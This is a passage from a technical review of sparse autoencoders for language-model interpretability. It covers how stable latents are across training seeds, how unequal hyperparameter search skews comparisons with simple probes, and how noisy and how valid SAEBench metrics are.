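The theorem assumes a special set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, which is more than $10^{360}$ for an SAE with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. Fewer examples may be enough, but the theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve, so it guarantees nothing about them.

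*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two SAEs can have dissimilar decoder vectors and still reconstruct the data perfectly when the data are so simple that all activations lie on one line. One SAE can use two decoder vectors that lean away from the line in opposite directions, because their sideways parts cancel. A second SAE can do the same with vectors that lean in another pair of directions. If all four vectors lean by 60°, no cosine similarity between the two SAEs' vectors exceeds 0.25.

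Song and colleagues' artificial test used 16 true features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true features and standard SAEs scored 0.63. The comparison probably favoured TopK, which received the correct $k$ in advance. The features also had negative strengths half the time, which a ReLU latent can't produce.

On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite order, with ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), TopK was again the most stable, this time on the image model DINOv2. With about 30 active latents, TopK had a matching score of 0.88 and ReLU 0.75. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents that each have to reconstruct the input, scored 0.67. The most stable design therefore seems to depend on the data and perhaps on the measure.

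These studies agree that the choice of design can change consistency a lot while changing reconstruction very little. The three designs on DINOv2 all explained between 93% and 96% of the variance. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports that training latents in a fixed order can improve consistency over Matryoshka SAEs. But when Gerasimov and colleagues reduced instability by giving more weight to directions in which activations vary little, explained variance dropped substantially.

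Seed variance is partly a result of tuning. A team that chooses its SAE only by reconstruction or benchmark score cannot expect it to be reproducible.

### Performance settles before features do

If performance and features can vary independently, one might settle earlier in training than the other. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by training four SAE designs on a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3-8B, and comparing each SAE with one trained on all 500 million.

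The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The scores are for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations. The best value is 1. The last column counts shared latents by the rule Paulo and Belrose used.

| Training tokens | Loss recovered | Probing with one latent | Interpretability | Latents shared with the 500-million-token SAE |
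|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.732 | 0.815 | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.787 | 0.833 | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.729 | 0.835 | 28.9% |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.765 | 0.821 | – |

The SAE trained on 1% of the data came within 0.01 of the full SAE on loss recovered, but the two shared almost no latents. Their dictionaries were still somewhat related. The encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 66.6% of latents, although the average decoder similarity was only 0.454.

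The other scores had not clearly settled. Probing accuracy rose, fell and rose again by around 0.05, which may be noise from single runs. For ReLU SAEs, the full data improved probing by 0.018 compared with 5 million tokens. This difference was statistically significant and about the size of the gap in many comparisons. For BatchTopK, the significance tests used only four pairs of SAEs, so they could easily miss a difference of that size.

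This experiment also compares amounts of data, not training seeds. Ghosh and colleagues print three examples of matched latents, two of which have the same index in both SAEs. As with the PaliGemma 2 SAEs, this suggests both SAEs started from the same weights. SAEs with independent seeds might agree even less.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, whose abstract also appears under the title *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, compares seeds. It measures every similarity score against a random-dictionary null, the score that random vectors would get.

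The null is well above zero. Two random vectors in $d$ dimensions usually have a cosine similarity near zero, but each latent is compared with its nearest neighbour among $m$ candidates. The largest of $m$ random similarities is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}},$$

which is a slight overestimate. For GPT-2, with 768 dimensions and 16,384 latents, this gives 0.16. In smaller models the null is higher. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports a final similarity of 0.73 for its 128-dimensional model and calls this 2.44 times the random value, which puts the null at about 0.30.

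In the null-calibrated study, with limited training on stored activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the null (at most about 0.305 if the null were 0.30). Judging by their decoder vectors, the SAEs had little more in common than random dictionaries. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in when latents fire and what they do improved more slowly.

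Each measure needs its own chance baseline. In Song and colleagues' artificial test, which has only eight dimensions, a rough calculation gives two random dictionaries a score of about 0.6, so the standard SAE's 0.63 was hardly better than chance. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a match at 0.7 almost never happens by chance.

The null-calibrated study also treats pairs of seeds as dependent. Five SAEs make ten pairs, but each SAE is in four of them, so one unusual run affects four of the ten similarity scores.

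For another kind of control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the latents were stable, but their automatic descriptions could still score highly.

### Which claims survive a new seed

Claims about reconstruction are the safest, since reconstruction depends mainly on latents that recur in nearly every run. Average results for probes with many latents will probably hold too. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, chose the best 16 or 128 latents for each dataset, so with a new seed their procedure could choose replacements for any that disappeared. This is an inference, because none of these studies retrained SAEs from several seeds and repeated a comparison with a simple baseline.

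Results that depend on a single latent are less secure. In the plane example, a single-latent probe works for one seed and may fail for the other. Averaging over many concepts would hide much of this variation, but the result for a particular concept could change with the seed.

Claims about features need evidence about the features themselves. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest filtering latents by stability before interpreting them. If a latent reappears in all of ten further runs, its probability of reappearing is at least 0.74, with 95% confidence. About half the latents in their main experiment would probably pass this test, so training ten more SAEs would make it possible to defend claims about many individual features.

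A feature that recurs across seeds need not be one that the model uses, because all the runs share a training objective and could share its biases. A good performance score doesn't show that the model uses the features either. Korznikov and colleagues found that, on artificial data with known features, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features.

When a latent is unstable across seeds, the hardest claim to defend is that the SAE found a concept that PCA did not. SAEs trained with different seeds may have only a subspace in common, and PCA can find subspaces too.

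## How much of a gap unequal hyperparameter search can produce

Suppose an SAE and a simple method are equally good, and random configurations of each have an average accuracy of 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A team tries 20 configurations of the SAE and keeps the best, but runs the simple method once with its default settings. On average, the SAE will score about 0.849 and the simple method 0.83, a lead of nearly 0.02 that comes entirely from the search.

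The best of $n$ independent scores is below $x$ only if all $n$ of them are. If one score is below $x$ with probability $F(x)$, this happens with probability $F(x)^n$. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) derives from this the expected best score,

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n f(x) F(x)^{n-1}\, dx,$$

where $f$ is the density of a single score. For a normal distribution, the integral equals the mean plus $c_n$ standard deviations, and $c_n$ depends only on $n$. Five trials give $c_5 = 1.16$, and 20 give $c_{20} = 1.87$. Going from one trial to five adds slightly more than going from five to 50. The worst asymmetry is therefore often between a method that someone tuned a little and one that nobody tuned at all.

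### Real gains and lucky ones

The example ignores the noise in validation scores. Let the true accuracy vary between configurations with variance $q^2$ and let the noise have variance $e^2$. Validation scores then have variance $q^2 + e^2$, so the winner's validation score lies on average

$$c_n\sqrt{q^2+e^2}$$

above the mean. Only a share $q^2/(q^2+e^2)$ of that excess is real, and the rest is luck. The winner's true accuracy is therefore higher than average by

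$$\frac{c_n\,q^2}{\sqrt{q^2+e^2}}.$$

The table uses $q = e = 0.01$. This much noise is what about 1,275 validation items produce at an accuracy of 0.85.

| Trials | $c_n$ | Real gain | Gain in the validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.018 | 0.035 |

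With 20 trials, a team that reports the validation score claims a gain of 0.026, of which 0.013 is real and the rest is luck. Scoring the best trial on a fresh test split removes the luck, but it doesn't correct for unequal tuning, because the other method might also have made the real gain with 20 trials.

Small validation sets make the search less useful and its result more misleading. With 100 validation items instead of 1,275, the real gain from 20 trials falls to 0.005 and the apparent gain rises to 0.069.

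These formulas assume normal distributions and independent configurations, and real searches break both assumptions. Accuracy can't exceed 1, and if most of the spread comes from a few very poor settings, the best setting gains less than the formula predicts. Neighbouring points on a grid tend to have similar scores, so ten of them are equivalent to fewer than ten independent trials. If the noise has correlation $r$ between configurations because they share validation items, $e^2$ becomes $e^2(1-r)$ in both formulas. A search that uses earlier results to choose the next configuration can do better than random search with the same number of trials.

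The method's best configuration is hard to evaluate, even with a fresh test split, because the search may not have tried it, or another configuration may have scored higher by chance. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) reports that no unbiased estimator exists for the highest true average among several noisy options.

### Two precedents from 2018

Unequal tuning affected comparisons in other areas of machine learning before anyone compared SAEs with probes. In 2018, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom retuned several neural language models, including the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s that newer designs had reportedly surpassed. They tuned it on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, with 1,500 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, an automatic search that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. The tuned LSTM outperformed the newer designs.

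In the same year, Mario Lucic and colleagues compared generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images by training one network to fool another. With enough tuning and random restarts, most variants reached similar scores, although researchers had claimed that many were better than the original.

Lucic and colleagues also used the bootstrap to estimate how good the best run would be at a given budget. They drew $n$ of the finished runs at random with replacement, recorded the best score, repeated this many times and averaged the results.

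### Scores as a function of the budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, replaced the resampling with an exact formula. Suppose a team has finished $B$ random trials with validation scores $v_1, \dots, v_B$. The expected validation performance with a budget of $n$ trials is

$$\hat{E}_n = \sum_{v} v\,\Big(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\Big), \qquad \hat{P}(V \le v) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}[v_i \le v],$$

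where the first sum runs over the different scores observed. The bracket is the probability that $v$ is the best of $n$ scores drawn from the finished runs. (The original paper divides by $n$ in the second formula, where it needs $B$.) Plotting this for every $n$ up to $B$ shows how each method improves with tuning, and it costs nothing beyond the search itself.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average, because it can draw the same run more than once. They use all sets of $n$ different runs instead:

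$$\hat{U}_n = \sum_{j=n}^{B} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\, v_{(j)},$$

where $v_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th lowest score.

In an invented example with four trials per method, the simple method scores 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, and the SAE scores 0.70, 0.74, 0.80 and 0.86.

| Budget | Simple method, first formula | SAE, first formula | Simple method, unbiased | SAE, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
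| 1 | 0.815 | 0.775 | 0.815 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.821 | 0.809 | 0.823 | 0.820 |
| 3 | 0.824 | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.845 |
| 4 | 0.826 | 0.837 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

The simple method is better with one or two trials, and the SAE is better with three or four. Reporting only the best scores, 0.83 and 0.86, hides this. With four trials, the bias lowers the SAE's estimate by 0.023 but the simple method's by only 0.004, so it favours the method whose scores vary less. In a simulation by Tang and colleagues with 25 runs per method, the biased estimate ranked the wrong network first at budgets of 20 to 25.

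They also found that bootstrap intervals for the expected best score are unreliable. With 50 runs and a budget of 20 trials, 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

Dodge and colleagues found cases where the ranking of methods changed with the tuning budget. On a five-level sentiment task, logistic regression had higher expected accuracy than a convolutional neural network at budgets below ten trials, but lower expected accuracy at larger budgets. On another sentiment task, simple word vectors were best with less than two hours of training, a larger pretrained model with fixed weights was best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning that model was best with ten days.

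Readers can rarely apply such a correction to a published result. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% reported how many trials they ran.

### What an equal budget means

The number of trials is the easiest part of a search to equalise. Kantamneni and colleagues gave each method ten settings, and AxBench tried as many steering strengths for each latent as for each of its other directions. But the same number of trials helps some methods more, because search adds $c_n$ times the standard deviation between settings. If the true accuracy of logistic regression has a standard deviation of 0.005 between settings and that of an SAE probe has one of 0.02, ten noise-free trials add 0.008 to the first and 0.031 to the second. This isn't necessarily unfair, since the method with the larger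 spread may also start from a lower average.

Equal numbers of trials can take very unequal amounts of compute. In the five-level sentiment task, one trial of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on a CPU, while one trial of the convolutional network took 39 seconds on a GPU, so all 50 trials of logistic regression took as long as two trials of the network. The network would therefore need a far larger budget of compute time to catch up than the ten trials suggest.

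Labelled examples are part of the tuning budget too, because using them to choose a latent is a search over thousands of candidates. If an SAE has 16,384 latents that fire independently and are all unrelated to the concept, the best one will still classify 100 balanced examples with an accuracy of about 0.7. A probe fits thousands of weights to the same examples and can overfit just as badly, so both methods need to be evaluated on held-out examples. Giving both the same labels is fair only if these include the labels that the researchers used to pick the latent.

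Researcher effort is the hardest part of tuning to measure. Dodge and colleagues point out that people who know a method well search better hyperparameter ranges, and that nobody records the years of experience that helped them choose those ranges. This can favour logistic regression, which has sensible defaults, or the SAE, if the team has spent years training SAEs.

A practitioner may care only about the total cost. If training an SAE costs $F$, the practitioner uses it for $m$ tasks and each task costs a further $v$, the cost per task is

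$$\frac{F}{m} + v.$$

If training an SAE takes 100 GPU hours and the SAE then saves six GPU minutes per task compared with a probe, it breaks even after 1,000 tasks. If it saves nothing per task, only better results can justify training it.

An unequal comparison can still be informative if the method with the smaller budget wins, because more tuning should only increase its lead. A win for the method with the larger budget is harder to interpret, since the cause may be the method, the budget or both. The Google DeepMind team put more work into its SAEs than into its linear probes, and the SAEs still lost, so unequal tuning is a poor explanation for that result.

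### Whether training the SAE counts

Each language model and layer needs its own SAE. Trying another width or L0 means another full training run, while trying another regularisation strength for a probe takes seconds. A comparison that ignores this difference understates the compute SAEs require for anyone who can't download a trained one.

The opposite answer is that a released SAE is shared infrastructure, like the language model itself. Nobody counts the compute used to train Gemma as part of a linear probe's budget. SAE training also uses no labels from the task, so it can't overfit to the task the way a supervised search can.

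The compute used to train SAEs should count when the claim is that SAEs are worth building, but not when the advice is for someone who has one task and a public SAE for the right layer. In either case, when released SAEs are chosen by their scores on the task, each SAE tried counts as a trial in the search.

An expensive search during SAE training may also bring little advantage on the task, because developers usually choose by reconstruction or another general measure. If that measure has a correlation of $\rho$ with accuracy on the task, and both are normally distributed, the expected gain on the task is

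$$c_n\,\rho\,q.$$

With 20 training runs, $\rho = 0.3$ and $q = 0.01$, the gain is 0.006. Choosing by validation accuracy on the task itself, with the noise in the table above, raises $\rho$ to 0.71 and the gain to 0.013. A small search can therefore produce a larger gain than a large one if it uses a better selection measure.

### A coefficient tuned on the reported measure

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) compares TopK SAEs trained with an added penalty to ordinary TopK SAEs. An untuned baseline causes the same problem in a comparison between SAEs as in one between an SAE and a probe. One version of the penalty pushes down the activations that TopK is about to discard, and the other concentrates activation in fewer latents. The SAEs have 8,192 latents and are trained on vision models' representations of images, in 18 combinations of three models, two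 image collections and three values of $k$ (32, 64 and 128).

The paper's main measure is monosemanticity, the average similarity between images that activate the same latent, weighted toward strong activations. Each penalty has a coefficient $\lambda$ that sets its strength. For every combination, the paper uses the $\lambda$ with the highest monosemanticity on the validation set, provided that reconstruction is no worse than the baseline's, and reports monosemanticity on the test set. The baseline has $\lambda = 0$ and otherwise the same settings, so it gets no such search. The paper doesn't report how many values of $\lambda$ were tried.

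Jacquier and colleagues average scores over three training seeds, and the standard deviation between seeds is at most 0.003. If the penalty had no effect and scores varied only with the seed, the best of 20 such averages would be up to about 0.003 too high by luck. Evaluating on the test set wouldn't correct this, because the SAEs evaluated there are the same ones that benefited from lucky seeds.

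With the first penalty, monosemanticity rises by 0.008 to 0.128, which is too much to be explained by luck of this kind. With the second, the six changes measured on SigLIP2, one of the vision models, are between −0.001 and 0.003. A hyperparameter search could produce changes that small even if the penalty had no effect.

An equal search, for example over other learning rates or training lengths, might also have improved the baseline. Jacquier and colleagues argue that the exact choice of $\lambda$ matters little because monosemanticity improves over a broad range of values, which they show for one image collection with $k = 64$. However, the values they chose differ between combinations by a factor of 12 for the first penalty and 100 for the second, so a single value fixed in advance might not work for all of them.

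Results that the search did not optimize are better evidence. The first penalty also raised class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class, in all nine tests. SAEs trained on one image collection and tested on the other kept their advantage in all 18 cases, though in one case by only 0.001. The first penalty therefore very likely helps, but the size of its advantage over an equally tuned baseline is unknown.

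### A baseline checked against an outside one

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, change how the encoder scores its latents. In an ordinary SAE, the score depends on the length of the activation vector as well as its direction, so long vectors can activate latents that match them poorly. The new encoder computes

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\|x\|^{a}\cos(x, w_i) + b_i,$$

where $x$ is the activation minus the decoder's bias and $w_i$ is the latent's encoder vector. Training determines $a$, which sets how much length matters. With $a = 0$ it doesn't matter at all, and with $a = 1$ the score is the ordinary one up to scale. In another version, each latent has its own $a$ and $b$.

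The ordinary SAE and the version with separate values use the same training recipe from SAEBench. On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, after 500 million training tokens, probing with the best single latent gives an average accuracy of 0.667 for the ordinary SAE and 0.813 for the other, over three seeds each.

Naihin and Stambler also compared their baseline with an SAE that Karvonen and colleagues trained independently, using the same recipe but different code. Both scored about 0.679, so it is unlikely that the new encoder won because of a mistake in the baseline. The matching scores don't show that the recipe is the best one for ordinary SAEs, since both SAEs used it. In another test, the version with a single $a$ reconstructed better than the ordinary SAE at every learning rate tried, but that test didn't measure probing.

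The new encoder benefited from a search over designs. The paper lists 14 alternatives to the ordinary encoder, and several failed because most latents died or reconstruction collapsed. Only three have probing scores from the full-length runs: 0.783, 0.800 and 0.815 with one seed. Even the lowest is 0.116 above the baseline, so picking the best of the three explains little of the lead.

A search of 20 noise-free trials over ordinary settings would produce a lead of 0.146 only if the standard deviation between configurations were about 0.08, eight times the value in the opening example.

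The paper's results suggest that variation this large can occur. Three of its experiments train the ordinary SAE on 50 million tokens at nominally the same settings, yet its probing accuracy is 0.530, 0.731 and 0.694. The paper doesn't explain the differences. The new encoder scored higher each time, at 0.648, 0.816 and 0.766, so whatever changed between the experiments affected both methods. But a reader who compared the ordinary SAE's 0.731 from the second experiment with the new encoder's 0.648 from the first would conclude that the ordinary SAE was better.

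## Whether benchmark differences exceed seed and evaluation noise

A score can change even when the method stays the same, as it did for Naihin and Stambler's ordinary SAE, so readers need to know the size of this variation to interpret a gap between two methods. Chanin measured it for SAEBench, the suite used for many of the probing and interpretability scores above.

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test SAEs on more than reconstruction, and used it to score over 200 SAEs of seven designs. The audit covers six of its benchmarks, one of which joined the suite later:

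- **Sparse probing** fits a probe on the best $k$ latents for each concept, using five datasets.
- **sae-probes** does the same on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, with cross-validated regularisation.
- **Autointerp** is the describe-and-predict test of interpretability.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** switches off the latents most linked to a misleading cue, such as gender, and measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears.
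- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the latents that matter most to one class and measures how much more that class's probe suffers than the others.
- **RAVEL** is a causal editing test, like the one Korznikov and colleagues used.

Karvonen and colleagues require every metric to be deterministic. Fixing the random seed achieves this, but a repeatable score can still be high just because of the seed chosen.

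### Scoring one SAE five times

Chanin ran each benchmark five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, changing only the evaluation seed. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single scores that counts as reliable at the 95% level.

| Benchmark | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
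| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

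The threshold follows from the variance of a difference. If two scores have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, their difference has variance $2\sigma^2$. The audit estimates $\sigma$ by the standard deviation $s$ of five scores, so the test uses a $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} = 2.776 \times 1.414 \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

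If $\sigma$ were known exactly, the multiplier would be 2.77. It is larger here because five scores give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$, with a 95% confidence interval from about $0.6s$ to $2.9s$.

Averaging $S$ evaluation reseeds for each SAE lowers the threshold to

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}.$$

This gives about $2.27s$ for three reseeds and $1.46s$ for five. The paper prints $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which are what its formula gives without the $\sqrt{2}$. A reader who used the printed values would accept differences about 30% too small. The formula also assumes that $s$ comes from the new scores. If $s$ comes from the table above, there are still only four degrees of freedom with five reseeds per SAE, so the multiplier is 1.76.

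For TPP, the difference needed to exceed evaluation noise can be larger than the score itself. Karvonen and colleagues focus on 20 latents when they present TPP results. At that setting, the Gemma Scope SAE has a mean score of 0.045 and a standard deviation of 0.016, so two single scores would have to differ by about 0.063 to exceed the noise.

The thresholds don't transfer well to other SAEs. Chanin repeated the test on three more and warns that the standard deviation varies by up to about a factor of two, but it varies by more than that in the tables. For SCR with 500 latents, it ranges from 0.007 on a Llama SAE to 0.060 on a GPT-2 SAE. For sparse probing with one latent, it ranges from 0.003 to 0.009, though much of that range could be noise, since each standard deviation is estimated from only five scores.

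The threshold may also be too strict when researchers score both SAEs with the same evaluation seed. Both evaluations then use the same random choices, such as data splits, so some of the noise may cancel, though the audit doesn't measure how much.

### Training one recipe three times

To see how much noise training adds, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with three seeds each. The variants differ only in how many nested groups of latents are sampled at each training step, from one to four. SAE developers often compare small changes like this.

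Each run contributes nine snapshots, taken at intervals during training after a warm-up period. Let $x_{v,s,t}$ be the score of variant $v$ with seed $s$ at snapshot $t$. The three variance components are

$$V_{\text{variant}} = \mathrm{Var}_v\big(\mathrm{mean}_{s,t}\, x_{v,s,t}\big),$$

$$V_{\text{seed}} = \mathrm{mean}_v\big(\mathrm{Var}_s(\mathrm{mean}_t\, x_{v,s,t})\big),$$

$$V_{\text{snapshot}} = \mathrm{mean}_{v,s}\big(\mathrm{Var}_t\, x_{v,s,t}\big).$$

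The first measures differences between the variants, the second measures differences between seeds of the same variant, and the third measures changes within a single run. The table gives each as a share of their sum.

| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 25% | 9% | 66% |
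| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Autointerp | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, 10 latents | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 9% | 64% | 26% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

For sparse probing with one latent, the standard deviation between seeds is nearly four times the standard deviation between variants. The seed matters much less for sae-probes. One likely reason is that a new seed changes which latents exist, and a missing latent affects the sparse probing average over five datasets more than the sae-probes average over 113.

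In simulations of pure noise, the variant share exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 trials, so the audit treats a metric as reliable if its variant share is above 20%. Seven of the 34 metrics meet this threshold. Four of them measure reconstruction or the share of latents that are alive. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and the RAVEL disentanglement score.

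However, the simulation drew every score independently, so it contained no seed effects. If the variants are equally good and only the seed matters, each variant's average over three seeds still varies, with a third of the seed variance, and the variant share comes to about 25% by chance. An F-test avoids this problem by comparing the differences between variants with the differences between seeds. The rounded shares give an $F$ of about 10 for sae-probes with one latent, 8 with five latents and 3 for RAVEL. Significance at the 5% level requires about 4.1, so both sae-probes results are significant but the RAVEL result isn't.

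A low variant share doesn't prove that a metric is bad, because the four variants might be equally good at what it measures. Reconstruction error ranks them in the same order for every seed, but an SAE with slightly better reconstruction doesn't necessarily have better latents. A low share does mean that a single run of each variant can't show which is better.

On nine of the 34 metrics, the best variant is different for each of the three seeds. Chanin notes that chance alone could produce this. If the four variants were equally good, the best variant would differ across all three seeds 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 metrics.

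### Why the reseed threshold is too small for comparing methods

The threshold of $3.93s$ applies to two particular SAEs, not to the training methods behind them. If training seeds add variance $\sigma_{\text{train}}^2$ to the evaluation variance $\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2$, the difference between one run of each method has variance

$$2\big(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{eval}}^2\big),$$

and the reseed threshold leaves out the first term.

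Chanin reports shares of variance for the Matryoshka SAEs, not absolute variances, so the size of the training-seed variance has to come from another source. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, the accuracy of the best single latent had a standard deviation of 0.026 across three training seeds, on the same layer of the same model. Evaluation noise for this kind of probing was only 0.009. If 0.026 were the exact value, two methods with one run each would have to differ by about 0.072 for the difference to exceed noise, which is twice the reseed threshold of 0.035. Because 0.026 is estimated from only three runs, the required difference rises to 0.158.

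A logistic regression probe has no training-seed noise, so only the SAE contributes that noise to a comparison between the two. With the same value of 0.026, the threshold would be about 0.05 plus an allowance for the probe's evaluation noise.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs at several sparsity levels, partly to distinguish real improvements from statistical noise. This helps because each level requires a new training run, but if the runs start from the same seed, that seed may shift all their scores in the same direction.

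### Whether the benchmarks measure quality

A benchmark score with little noise can still fail to measure SAE quality. Chanin first checked for this by tracking four quite different SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. Scores on sae-probes and autointerp rose during training, but TPP with 50 or more latents fell for all four SAEs, and SCR with 10 latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. The SAEs were unlikely to be getting worse, so the falling scores probably reflect something other than quality.

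The audit measures how well each metric separates clearly different designs by dividing the spread between the same four SAEs by the typical jitter between snapshots. The ratio is 14.2 for reconstruction error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for sparse probing with one latent and 1.8 for autointerp. The metrics also rank these four SAEs more consistently than they rank the similar Matryoshka variants, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.08.

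The audit also scored 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features and compared their benchmark scores with how closely their decoder vectors matched the true features. Sparse probing with 16 latents had a rank correlation of 0.49 with that match for single features and 0.87 for combinations of features. TPP with 10 latents had essentially no correlation with it. For SCR, the correlation fell from 0.65 with 10 latents to −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 latents, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all.

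Sparse probing also reaches a ceiling on the artificial data. With 16 latents and single features, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. So a tie between two good SAEs on this measure is weak evidence that they are equally good.

### How much of a score comes for free

Chanin also damaged a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents in two ways. One version keeps the encoder but shuffles the decoder vectors among latents. The other is the random-weight control, in which about 125 latents fire on each token, as in the trained SAE. The table gives means and standard deviations over three evaluation seeds. The probing benchmarks use five latents, and SCR and TPP use 10.

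| Benchmark | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 ± 0.004 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.744 ± 0.008 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.745 ± 0.003 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 ± 0.010 | 0.790 ± 0.005 | 0.694 ± 0.012 |
| SCR | 0.208 ± 0.025 | −0.002 ± 0.039 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |
| TPP | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 ± 0.004 | 0.290 ± 0.002 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |

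The trained SAE scores 0.114 higher than the random one on sparse probing, far more than evaluation noise could explain. But if guessing scores about 0.5, the random SAE's score of 0.744 gives it two thirds of the trained SAE's lead over guessing. Someone who hadn't seen this control might take 0.744 for the score of a weak but meaningful SAE.

Shuffling the decoder makes no difference to the probing and autointerp scores, because these benchmarks only use the encoder.

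The paper says that TPP scores for both damaged SAEs fall well outside the noise, but its numbers don't support this. With three reseeds each, the difference is 0.042 for the shuffled decoder, below the noise threshold of about 0.048, and 0.044 for random weights, below the threshold of about 0.047.

To save compute, this experiment used fewer datasets for sparse probing and SCR, and 200 latents instead of 1,000 for autointerp. The scores in the table are comparable with one another but not with those in the earlier table.

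The audit used only three training seeds, so its estimates of variance shares are rough, and the four quite different SAEs had one seed each. All the SAEs in the training experiments come from one layer of one language model, and the Matryoshka runs may have been too short to converge. The audit leaves out AxBench, so it doesn't estimate the noise in the steering results. It also compares SAEs only with other SAEs, not with probes on raw activations.

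### How the scoring pipeline moves interpretability scores

Reseeding an evaluation leaves the rest of the autointerp procedure unchanged, but papers also differ in the texts, language models and prompts they use. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed these one at a time for BatchTopK SAEs on Pythia 160M and Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model. They aimed for about 250 latents per experiment and used Gemini Flash for all scoring.

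They used four kinds of score. Detection, in which a language model decides which texts activate a latent, is the closest to SAEBench's autointerp. To measure how stable each latent's score is, they computed the intraclass correlation coefficient,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where the first variance is between latents and the second is between scores of the same latent under different conditions. A value near 1 means that latents keep their scores when the conditions change. By convention, anything below 0.5 is poor. The table gives the results for detection.

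| What changed | ICC, Pythia | ICC, Apertus | Range of average scores, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection (four) | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.655 to 0.688 |
| Random draw of activating texts (five) | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.611 to 0.629 |
| Model that writes the description (two) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.637 to 0.643 |
| Wording of the description (four) | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.660 to 0.671 |
| SAE design (three) | – | – | 0.657 to 0.678 |

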